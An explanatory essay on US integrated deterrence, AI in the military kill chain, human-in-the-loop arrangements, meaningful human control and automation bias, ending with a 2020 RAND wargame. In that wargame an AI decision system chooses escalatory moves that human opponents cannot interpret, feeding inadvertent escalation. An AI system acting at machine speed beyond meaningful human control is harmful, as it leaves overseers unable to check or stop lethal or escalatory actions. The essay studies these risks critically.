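# Integrated Deterrence, Military AI and Human Judgment at Machine Speed

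## Deterrence, fast decisions and the human role: the basic ideas

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that an attack would do it more harm than good. The practice is ancient, but most of the theory dates from the first two decades of the nuclear age. Integrated deterrence, a recent American version, was the central idea of US defence policy from 2021 to 2025. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) aimed to prevent aggression by combining its land, sea, air, space and cyber forces with other arms of government and with allies, so that an opponent would face all of them together.

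Combining so many parts requires a lot of information and quick decisions, and the planners looked to artificial intelligence for help with both. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. Even if both claims are true, a person may have so little time for the final decision that it is a formality. This problem grows as operations approach machine speed, a pace set by computers and too fast for a person to weigh each step.

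### How deterrence works

A deterrent threat needs capability, credibility and communication. The defender must have the means to carry out the threat, and the opponent must believe that it would and know which act would trigger the response. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of the 1960s shaped the field, treated deterrence as bargaining. On this view a threat also contains a promise, because "Cross this line and we fire" deters only if the opponent trusts that it will not be fired on if it stays behind the line.

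The political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing in the same period, separated two ways of spoiling the attacker's bargain. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. Cost imposition, which Snyder and other older writers call punishment, threatens losses greater than the gains. (The 2022 US strategy adds resilience, the ability to absorb a blow and recover.)

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. A government values an island at 100 and thinks an attack has an 80% chance of taking it, so the expected gain is 80. It thinks retaliation is 90% likely and would do damage of 50, so the expected loss is 45 and attacking is worthwhile. If the defender buys mines and anti-ship missiles that cut the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain falls to 40, which is less than the expected loss. The defender could instead threaten damage of 100, which raises the expected loss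 to 90, more than the original expected gain of 80. But this threat deters only while the attacker believes it. If the attacker comes to think retaliation is only 70% likely, the expected loss falls to 70 and attacking is worthwhile again.

Snyder thought denial was more believable than punishment because a country that resists an invasion is doing what it would want to do anyway, whereas one that retaliates after losing the island gains little and invites a counterattack. The choice also involves budgets. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) models a defender who must divide resources between denial, which acts on the attacker's forces, and punishment, which acts on civilian values.

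Speed affects this calculation most clearly through denial. A defender that can find and hit more ships in the first hours of an invasion lowers the invader's chance of success. But speed can also harm communication, because an opponent needs time to read a signal, and a fast automatic response may send a message that no government intended. Strategists worry about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens through steps that neither side intended to escalate it. They also worry about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. If each side believes that the other could destroy its launchers within minutes, waiting becomes dangerous for both.

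### The kill chain

A "kill chain" is the series of steps armed forces take from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Pentagon's manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists six steps for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

For example, a truck carrying an anti-ship missile has just left its shelter. In the find step, a sensor detects something, and analysts judge whether it could be a target. They may pass it on, keep looking, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the truck, identify it, pinpoint its location and estimate how long it will stay exposed. They then track it. If the sensors lose it when it drives into a tunnel, they will probably have to repeat the fix step.

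Most of the judgment happens in the fourth step, confusingly called "target". Staff check that the truck meets the commander's criteria, that a strike would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), and that no other restriction forbids it. They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone nearby, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. The manual says this step "can be time-consuming due to the large number of requirements to satisfy". The next step, "engage", means sending the order and carrying out the strike while watching for any change that should stop it. The last, "assess", means taking a first look at the damage and, if necessary, recommending a second strike.

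AI can be used at nearly every step. Image-recognition software picks out vehicles in drone video and satellite pictures, which speeds up finding and fixing. Other programs merge radar returns, intercepted signals and images into a single track. In the target step, software ranks candidate targets and matches weapons to them. It can also draft courses of action (complete options for carrying out a military task) for the commander to choose from. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target. After the strike, software can help estimate the damage.

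Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, describes the main benefit as less time at each stage, with no stage replaced, and says analysts who scan imagery for enemy positions save up to 90% of their time. That figure is a best case from an interested party and covers only one task. *JP 3-60* gives a reason why such savings are uneven across the steps. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly use sensors and intelligence staff, while the target and engage steps use labour and decisions. If software multiplies the candidates reaching the target step and the number of people there stays the same, each candidate gets less attention.

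To reduce haste, the manual advises settling as much as possible beforehand, including who may approve what, which targets matter most, and how much risk to civilians the commander will accept. This is sensible, but it means that part of the judgment is made before anyone has seen the target.

Errors can also pass from one program in the chain to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this point about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. She said militaries link several algorithms, each with its own flaws, and each builds on the output of the others. If four linked programs were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right in only about 81% of cases. A person who sees only the final recommendation cannot easily tell where it went wrong.

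### Who decides, and who merely watches

Everything described so far could happen with a person making each decision. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or plans but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers include landmines in the category.

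Blanchard and Bruun explain that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person accepts its output and acts on it. The safety case for decision support rests entirely on that extra step, which protects civilians only to the extent that the person can challenge the output. The software also influences the decision earlier, because a program that ranks targets affects which ones the user looks at.

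In practice the boundary can depend on a system's settings. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires.

Military writers usually describe arrangements for human control by where the person stands in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses the three standard terms, which an incoming missile can illustrate. Suppose a warship's radar detects an object 30 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The crew and their computers need some of that time to establish a track, and the ship's interceptor needs some to reach the object, which leaves perhaps 50 seconds for a decision.

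- **Human in the loop.** The computer marks the object as hostile and recommends an interceptor. Nothing happens until an officer approves. If the officer hesitates too long, the missile hits the ship.
- **Human on the loop.** The computer will fire by itself when the time comes, while the officer watches and can stop it. If the officer hesitates too long, the interceptor flies, whether the object is a missile or an airliner.
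- **Human out of the loop.** The captain switched the system on earlier, with limits on where and at what it may fire. It now detects, selects and fires, and nobody aboard has a part in this particular shot.

In the first two arrangements, an officer may have the same screen and the same 50 seconds to decide. The arrangements differ in what happens if the officer does nothing, as people often do under time pressure. Navies accept automatic fire against missiles because a late shot can mean losing the ship and because few other things on the open sea approach at that speed. Neither reason readily applies to a strike on a building in a city.

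The labels can suggest more human control than an arrangement provides. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises it, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also counts a missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen as having a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it has no effect. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who, unlike Human Rights Watch, favoured such weapons, also wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

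### Meaningful human control

Dissatisfaction with such labels led to the phrase "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits it to Article 36, a British campaign group, in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. The phrase was a response to an inconsistency in British policy. In March 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and had argued that this could be legal.

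Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so requiring only "human control" rules out very little. The group wanted three conditions met for each individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, and the likely effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

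The list doesn't include a way to tell whether the resulting control is real. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), addresses that problem. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

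The first is tracking: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, it should register whether children are at the target, and the attack should change if they are. A record of correct answers does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well but was found to rely on snow in the background, so it would have labelled any husky in the snow a wolf.

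The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them accountable. That person need not be the one operating it. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, yet we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Tracing fails when no one person has both kinds of understanding. For example, the programmers may know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will take care, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

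Unlike Article 36's account, this one does not require a positive action just before each attack, so a ship's automatic defence could qualify if the right people had understood it and confined it to suitable conditions. But it requires those people to know much more, and the two philosophers doubted that commanders could meet that standard under the conditions of 2018. For a single decision, meaningful human control means that a person understands the situation, has time to judge it and can change the outcome.

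An operator's click on "approve" can fail both conditions. The main reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it persists even when other information contradicts the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found the bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

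Suppose an operator approves whatever the software recommends. The operator would still approve the strike if children were at the target, so the strike does not track the operator's reasons, however strongly he or she holds them. If the screen shows a location and a confidence score but not how the software arrived at them, the operator does not understand the system well enough for the strike to trace back to him or her. It may trace back to someone else, such as an engineer or a commander, but not because of the operator's click.

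But the US government has argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians, and a careful person with poor information may do worse than a good machine. Blanchard and Bruun add that software can free people for harder thinking by sifting data for them. That depends on whether commanders give the time saved to the people who check targets or use it to strike more targets.

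One proposal is to guarantee some of that time by law. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive decision, but it is not enough to find out who is inside a building, and no amount of time helps an operator who cannot see the evidence or has no real power to refuse. The same three questions are therefore worth asking about a ship's captain with a radar track, a targeting officer with a list and a president with a warning of nuclear attack: how much time did they have, what could they see, and could they have refused?

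## The 2022 National Defense Strategy: integrated deterrence adopted and dropped

Lloyd Austin, a retired general who became President Biden's defence secretary in January 2021, introduced integrated deterrence on 30 April that year. He was speaking in Hawaii at a ceremony for the new head of Indo-Pacific Command, the US headquarters for Asia and the Pacific. The prepared text, the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Remarks for the U.S. INDOPACOM Change of Command*, already links deterrence to speed. Austin said that the next major war would look very different from the last ones and that "we need to understand faster, decide faster, and act faster".

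Austin said the logic of deterrence had not changed, but the armed forces had to work together differently. For example, he said GPS satellites should keep working even if an enemy attacked them with missiles or hacking, and the United States might answer an incident at sea with a cyber operation hundreds of miles away.

Austin discussed the idea again twice in July, first before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in Washington and then in Singapore. Janes reported that in Singapore he added that the United States would tailor the mix to each region. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified strategy built on the concept in March 2022 and published an unclassified version on 27 October. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had forced the Pentagon to delay and rewrite the strategy, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, a comparison of recent strategies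 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### What the Pentagon meant to integrate

The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* describes integrated deterrence as working "seamlessly" across warfighting domains, theatres, the spectrum of conflict, all instruments of US national power, and alliances. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Theatres are regions of the world, which matter because an opponent in one may exploit a war in another. The spectrum of conflict runs from pressure short of war, which strategists call the grey zone, to nuclear attack. The instruments of national power include force, sanctions, export controls and diplomacy.

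Suppose a rival's coastguard starts blocking supplies to an ally's island outpost. Under integrated deterrence, the navy might escort the supply boats together with the ally while intelligence agencies publish pictures of the blockade. The Treasury would prepare sanctions, and commanders in Europe would keep enough forces ready that no rival there saw a chance to take advantage. Each step is ordinary, but making them happen together and convey the same message is difficult. Consulting allies also takes time, which fast operations may not allow.

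The Pentagon wanted the change because, it wrote, its earlier efforts at deterrence had suffered from competing priorities, vagueness about which acts it wanted to deter, and attempts to deter behaviour that military tools do not suit. It also blamed "stovepiping", in which separate organisations work without sharing information.

### The attacker's calculation

The strategy's stated aim is to reduce "competitors' perceptions of the net benefits of aggression relative to restraint". This can be written as an inequality. An attacker moves if

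p × G − C > R

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from succeeding, C the expected cost and R the value of restraint, meaning what the attacker expects if it does not attack. The strategy contains no such formula, but its three "logics" of deterrence fit the terms well.

Denial lowers p, for example through new anti-ship missiles, and resilience mostly does the same. If an attacker plans to begin by destroying the satellites US forces rely on, a large and varied fleet of satellites makes that first strike less useful. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, explained why the strategy treated resilience separately. He said that adversaries had studied American dependence on networks and had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on ways to attack them (Garamone, *New Strategy Seeks to Reinvigorate Deterrence in a Changing World*). Nobody can defend every point of such networks,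 so they have to keep working when damaged.

Cost imposition raises C, the cost to the attacker. The Pentagon distinguished direct costs from collective costs. Direct costs include missile strikes, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, nuclear retaliation. Collective costs are those an attacker bears because many countries respond together.

The government in the earlier example values the island at 100, thinks it has an 80% chance of seizing it and expects losses of 45. Suppose it also values restraint at 10, because peace brings trade and it may one day get the island by negotiation. Denial cuts its chance of success by 20 percentage points, and resilience cuts it by 10. Direct and collective measures each add 10 to its expected losses.

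| Measures taken | p × G − C | Decision if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 − 45 = 35 | Attack |
| Denial only | 60 − 45 = 15 | Attack |
| Resilience only | 70 − 45 = 25 | Attack |
| Cost imposition only | 80 − 65 = 15 | Attack |
| Denial and resilience | 50 − 45 = 5 | Restraint |
| Denial and cost imposition | 60 − 65 = −5 | Restraint |
| Resilience and cost imposition | 70 − 65 = 5 | Restraint |
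| All three | 50 − 65 = −15 | Restraint |

In this example, any two measures together are enough, but one alone is not. This is the argument for integration in its simplest form. However, I invented the numbers to produce this result, and real governments do not reason from agreed figures.

The table holds R constant, but a defender's own actions can change it. Suppose the attacker sees the defender arming the island and concludes that in five years its chance will be gone for good. Restraint might then be worth −20, so attacking now, at −15, would look better than waiting, even with all three measures in place. Historians often explain Japan's 1941 attack on the United States in roughly this way, since an American oil embargo had made delay look ruinous. The National Defense Strategy addressed this danger by telling planners to consider how a competitor thinks the status quo will develop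 if it does not use force, and it warned against "unknowingly driving competition to aggression".

All of these quantities are the attacker's estimates, so the true values matter only if the attacker knows them. Suppose the defender has taken all three measures, but the attacker's generals have missed the new missiles and the backup satellites, and its diplomats expect the allies to stay out. The attacker then calculates 80 − 55 = 25 and attacks. It will probably regret this, but deterrence has still failed. Conversely, if the attacker believes a bluff, the bluff deters as well as a real weapon until somebody tests it.

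A deterrent that depends on software is difficult to make credible because the software's effects are hard to observe. An opponent can count ships in satellite pictures, but it cannot easily see that a program has cut the time from detection to strike from an hour to a minute. If the defender demonstrates the program, the opponent may believe that it works but can also start looking for ways to defeat it.

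### Campaigning and escalation

Under the 2022 National Defense Strategy, deterrence was also supposed to be daily work. The Pentagon used "campaigning" to mean linked military activities, carried out in a planned order, that improve the US position short of war. Examples include exercises with allies, work on ports and airfields, and cyber operations that disrupt an opponent's hacking or prepare for a later conflict. Some of these activities are meant to make competitors doubt that they can succeed or act without being identified. The strategy also called for commanders to do fewer things and focus on the competitor activities that would do the most harm if left alone. It acknowledged that other departments' tools would often work better against grey-zone pressure.

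Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thought the definition of campaigning was too broad to set priorities. In the think tank's collection of responses to the 2022 strategy, Grieco called campaigning little more than a description of any defence strategy. That criticism of the definition seems right. The instruction to do less was more specific, but the public text did not list what commanders should stop doing.

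Acting every day against a nuclear-armed rival creates chances for accidents, and the strategy discusses how to manage escalation. It identifies inadvertent escalation as most likely in space and cyberspace, because states have not settled what counts as normal behaviour there or where the thresholds for escalation lie. A government that loses contact with a satellite may not know whether the cause was a fault, a hack or the first move of a war. The Pentagon promised to study how such crises might escalate, plan for periods when commanders can see and communicate less, make its command networks sturdier and keep communication channels open with competitors.

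These precautions are sensible, but they are in tension with another promise in the same document, to improve "the speed and accuracy of detection and targeting", because faster targeting also lets forces act sooner on a wrong reading. The strategy told planners to weigh crisis stability when designing new ways of fighting, but it set no standard for how much time a person should have to decide on a conventional strike. For nuclear launch, the Nuclear Posture Review published with the strategy did promise a human in the loop.

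### Where AI came in

In his April speech, Austin had described AI as a way to make decisions "with more speed and rigor". He gave a fuller account on 13 July 2021 before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and which had warned in March that the country was unprepared for AI competition with China. Defense One's *SecDef Teases New Deterrence Strategy, Vows Billions More for AI* (2021) reported that Austin promised nearly $1.5 billion over five years for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI hub, though this was a request because Congress decides the centre's funding. Austin said the department had more than 600 AI projects. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, had recently started a scheme to send data teams to the military's regional and functional commands.

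According to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'*, Austin said in the same speech that AI could contribute to all four parts of a new concept for fighting wars: joint fires (strikes that draw on several services), supply under attack, information advantage, and Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). JADC2 was the plan to link every sensor to every shooter. The Pentagon later renamed it CJADC2, adding "Combined", the military word for operations with allies.

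JADC2 was a plan to connect many systems without a single central machine. Over decades, the services had each bought their own radios, data formats and control software. If a navy drone filmed a missile launcher that an army battery could hit, the location might have to pass through several headquarters, sometimes by voice. Under JADC2, software would convert the drone's data to a common format and merge it with other reports of the same launcher. It would then find which weapons were in range and offer a commander the best matches.

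Planners wanted AI for this because there are too many possible pairings of launchers and targets for a staff to check by hand. Ten launchers and ten targets make 100 pairings. With 100 launchers and 200 targets there are 20,000, and the list changes whenever something moves or runs out of ammunition. A program must therefore rank the options and show the commander the top few. This is decision support, and a person may still approve every shot. But the person at the battery would act on data from another service's sensor and on a ranking from a program that neither service may fully understand. That makes it harder to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. A shared network can also spread one wrong identification to every unit on it.

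Austin responded to worries about control by listing five principles, under which the military's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. He also promised that the department would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable" any AI system that did not behave as intended. Losey (2021), in *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military*, gave two reasons for doubt. Critics argued that the speed of AI decisions would make it harder for people to monitor and override them, and senior officials had repeatedly refused to accept restrictions on AI decision-making, even in lethal action, for fear of falling behind rivals. The department can disable a faulty system only after someone notices a mistake, so the promise does not protect people from the first one.

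AI takes up much less room in the strategy than it had in the speeches. The strategy section does not name JADC2. The Pentagon called itself a "fast-follower" in AI and autonomy, meaning it would adopt what commercial firms developed, and promised reforms to get data and software to troops more quickly. The strategy lists autonomous systems among future tools for denial, and the Pentagon began to act on that part in 2023 with Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones. The strategy does not explain how much the integration it describes depended on software to sort the information.

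### Criticisms and replies

Many specialists thought the idea was not new. Grieco translated the Pentagon's definition as "old-fashioned deterrence" and wrote that it had been the basis of US grand strategy for decades. The concept's defenders did not really dispute this. Kathleen McInnis, whose CSIS commentary *'Integrated Deterrence' Is Not So Bad* is its best-known defence, agreed that deterrence must draw on every arm of government to work, because it is a form of political communication. McInnis argued that the Pentagon had forgotten this. Some officials used "deterrence" to mean nuclear weapons, others to mean a condition that troops could establish by turning up somewhere, and others to justify a budget line. Kahl likewise described the phrase as a way to "remind ourselves" that the work must be coordinated, and told the Defense Writers Group (2022), a forum for reporters, that the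 strategy had a lot of continuity with its 2018 predecessor. Such a reminder can be useful to an organisation as large as the Pentagon, but it is a modest idea on which to centre a national strategy.

Jeffrey Larsen and James Wirtz, who teach at the Naval Postgraduate School, supported integrated deterrence but found it vague and could not say what it covered. In *Obstacles to Integrating Deterrence*, Larsen and Wirtz (2025) asked whether it was a strategy or a way of organising the government, whether it included forcing an opponent to act as well as preventing it from acting, and whether it applied to every hostile act or only to major attacks. Inkstick's *A New Approach to Defending the United States* also objected that the concept gives little guidance on organising forces once deterrence has failed.

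The strategy itself contains a partial answer. It has separate passages on China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and attacks on US territory, each with its own mix of the three logics. The mix for China is mainly denial and resilience, while the mix for countries bordering Russia includes help with imposing costs. Another contributor to the Stimson collection thought this tailoring had merit, even though good deterrence had always required it. Larsen and Wirtz also overstated their case when they wrote that the defence strategy does not mention support from other agencies. It names sanctions, export controls and diplomacy, and refers to other departments throughout.

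But McInnis raised a problem with tailoring. Each opponent also watches how the United States deals with the others. If it moves ships from Europe to Asia to impress China, Russia may take the move as a sign of weakening interest in Europe. Neither Kahl nor the strategy explained how to keep a message meant for one opponent from reaching the rest.

Larsen and Wirtz reported that by the end of the Biden administration no person, office or agency was responsible for integrating deterrence. Officials outside the Pentagon suspected it of trying to "hijack" the idea, and the White House had not pushed it after 2022. The head of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, did say in remarks published by the command that it was building an operational framework for integrated deterrence with the other commands. That could coordinate military plans, but Strategic Command has no authority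 over civilian departments such as the Treasury. Larsen and Wirtz proposed giving responsibility for integration to a senior director on the National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff.

The same gap lies behind the complaint that the wrong department was in the lead. Grieco argued that the Pentagon had taken an idea for the whole government and made it the core of one department's plan, so the plan's success depended partly on officials the Pentagon did not control. Grieco thought the Pentagon should have kept to preparing for war and used the more precise idea of deterrence by denial. McInnis defended the concept but thought the president should lead it. Austin had addressed the issue in his April speech, before anyone made this criticism, saying that the military would "buttress" diplomacy and that force came last. That gives diplomacy priority over force but leaves open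 who would make the parts work together, as integrated deterrence requires.

Other critics suspected that integrated deterrence was an excuse to do less and spend less by passing military tasks to diplomats and allies. Kahl rejected this, saying "we need to do more, and others need to do more alongside us." The budget supports him on spending. Grieco, who criticised the concept, noted that US defence spending was rapidly approaching $1 trillion a year. A critic could reply that a government can spend more and still rely too heavily on sanctions, and the war in Ukraine made that argument hard to dismiss.

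Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a month before the strategy went to Congress. Before the invasion, the Biden administration had published intelligence about Russia's plans, sent Ukraine arms and threatened severe sanctions, but the president had ruled out sending troops. The Liberal Patriot's *The Trouble with "Integrated Deterrence"* called the invasion an example of integrated deterrence failing. It argued that a dictator can easily convince himself that he will withstand sanctions, and that the administration had tried to substitute economic and diplomatic threats for military ones.

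Hicks defended the concept that May, saying that Russia had not yet felt the full effect of sanctions and had not struck any NATO territory, according to Military Times' *After Ukraine invasion, is US deterrence strategy already outdated?* (2022). The first point does not help much, because effects felt after the invasion did not prevent it, though they may make the next threat of sanctions more believable to other countries. The second is true, but we cannot tell how much of it was due to anything new, because Russia already had good reason to avoid attacking a nuclear-armed alliance when Austin gave his first speech.

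In terms of the inequality, President Putin probably put p far too high, expecting a quick victory, and underestimated C, since the scale of the sanctions seems to have surprised the Kremlin. The United States had done little to persuade him that the invasion would fail militarily. Ukraine was therefore a fair test of threatening mainly economic costs, and that threat failed to deter him. The administration never attempted the full combination in the 2022 strategy there, so the invasion is weak evidence against it. Some officials argued that only American combat troops in Ukraine could have stopped him. If they were right, the combination would have had to include those troops, which President Biden had good reasons to withhold.

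### The 2026 strategy

The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 23 January 2026, never uses the phrase "integrated deterrence". Its four priorities are defending the US homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuilding the arms industry. The strategy attacks earlier administrations at length but does not argue against integrated deterrence by name.

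For China, the new strategy replaces integrated deterrence with "a strong denial defense along the First Island Chain", the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. The purpose is to convince China that aggression "will fail and is therefore not worth attempting in the first place". This approach relies almost entirely on p. It is also close to what Grieco recommended in 2022, and the Stimson Center's analysis of the new strategy praises it for returning the Pentagon to its military task. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a comment tracing the emphasis on denial to Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's current policy chief, who had long argued for it.

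Allies remain essential in the 2026 strategy, but on different terms. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to include them in every stage of planning, and *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy?*, from Australia's United States Studies Centre, notes that the Biden administration reportedly consulted many of them on the draft. But Larsen and Wirtz found that Washington had done little to discuss with them what integrated deterrence would mean for their own security. The 2026 strategy asks allies to spend 5% of national income on defence and security, and expects those in Europe, the Middle East and South Korea to take "primary responsibility" for their own regions with limited American help. The Stimson analysis points out that the strategy never explains what happens if allies don't spend that much, and argues that America's promise to strike anywhere in the world weakens their reason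 to do so.

Several parts of integrated deterrence survive without the name. Nuclear modernisation continues, and so does the threat of heavy costs, now expressed as the ability to carry out "devastating strikes" anywhere. Cyber defence remains, although resilience is no longer a main idea. The Pentagon also plans more talks with China's military about avoiding clashes and calming crises, which the 2022 strategy treated as part of escalation management. The new strategy also affects R in the inequality. It disclaims any wish to humiliate or strangle China and offers a peace that China "can also accept and live under", and a rival that finds peace tolerable has more to lose by attacking.

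The new strategy drops campaigning and the attempt to make the Pentagon's strategy a plan for coordinating the rest of the government. It is also less clear about what it is meant to deter. The CSIS comparison notes that it does not mention Taiwan, although secret guidance from March 2025 had reportedly made a Chinese seizure of the island the one scenario the Pentagon should plan against. Leaving Taiwan out may make trade talks easier while making the deterrent threat less clear.

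Larsen and Wirtz predicted in 2025 that the new administration would either adopt integrated deterrence or find a more appealing name for it. The administration has kept some parts of the concept and dropped the rest. It is unclear how far the commands and allied governments still use the old term. A new strategy does not automatically change the wording of existing plans, but officers have less reason to use a phrase that no longer helps to justify a budget.

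The new strategy also drops nearly all mention of AI. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that AI appears once, "for factories, not warfighting" (*New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'*, 2026). By DefenseScoop's count, the 2022 strategy referred to technology in some form more than 70 times. Pettyjohn feared that, because strategies are supposed to steer investment, leaving technology out would mean giving up the race for innovation.

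The armed forces had first sought speed as a means to integrated deterrence, but they kept pursuing it after the concept was dropped. Admiral Cooper praised the speed of AI tools in March 2026, two months after the strategy came out.

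## The RAND wargame of 2020: does speed strengthen or weaken deterrence?

Fast weapons can help deter an attack, but they can also make a crisis more dangerous. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a study of this problem, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. Drawing on theory more than sixty years old, they ran a wargame, an exercise in which people play the governments and commanders in an invented conflict. China faced the United States and its allies, both sides had AI and autonomous weapons, and the fighting went further than either side expected.

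### The fear of striking second

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial chance of war between two rational governments could multiply because each feared the other's fear. His example was an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

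A simplified version needs three quantities. Striking first costs a government a for certain, in casualties, retaliation and blame. Waiting costs nothing if the other side also waits, but costs b if the other side strikes. If the government puts the chance of that at q, waiting has an expected cost of q × b, so striking looks better when

q > a/b

With a = 20 and b = 100, the threshold is 0.2, so a government that sees a 15% chance of being attacked waits. Suppose both sides then buy faster weapons that can destroy twice as much before the victim responds. This raises b to 200 and lowers the threshold to 0.1, so a government that sees the same 15% chance now has reason to attack, even though neither side has become more hostile.

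Each government also knows that its rival's threshold for striking first has fallen. Suppose a government sees an 8% chance that its rival will attack out of ambition, which is below the 10% threshold. If it also sees a 5% chance that an otherwise peaceful rival will strike out of fear, the total risk is 8% plus 5% of the remaining 92%, or 12.6%, and the government should strike. Its rival can make the same calculation, so a strike out of fear is more likely than the 5% first estimated. With the older, slower weapons, 12.6% would have been well under the threshold and both would have waited.

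### How the game went

In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong described a future in which China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. The team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed. Junichi Fukuda recounts the game's moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body.

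China let AI make many battlefield decisions, but people still crewed most of its forces because they were old. Its opponents, the United States and Japan, kept people in charge of decisions but sent mostly uncrewed craft.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the link. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan administers and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to fire without human approval, and China only watched.

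Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

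These were the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong said. China fired missiles at the allied fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

### Why it escalated

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves only partly supports this, because people on the allied side decided to sink the submarine after several provocations, and they might have made the same decision if they had taken a day over it.

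Two other causes are easier to see. First, the Americans could not interpret a move that an AI had chosen. One ship's blockade of one port might have been a warning, a test or a mistake, and the allies had to respond without knowing which. Second, uncrewed ships and aircraft made tempting targets. Fukuda suggests that China may have thought it safe to attack them because nobody would die. But those attacks brought allied submarine hunters into waters where China had people.

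RAND's researchers concluded from this that escalation is generally least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, since people can stop to think and the loss of a drone creates less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and human lives are at risk. The allies had the safer combination and China the more dangerous one. But the allies' caution left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated.

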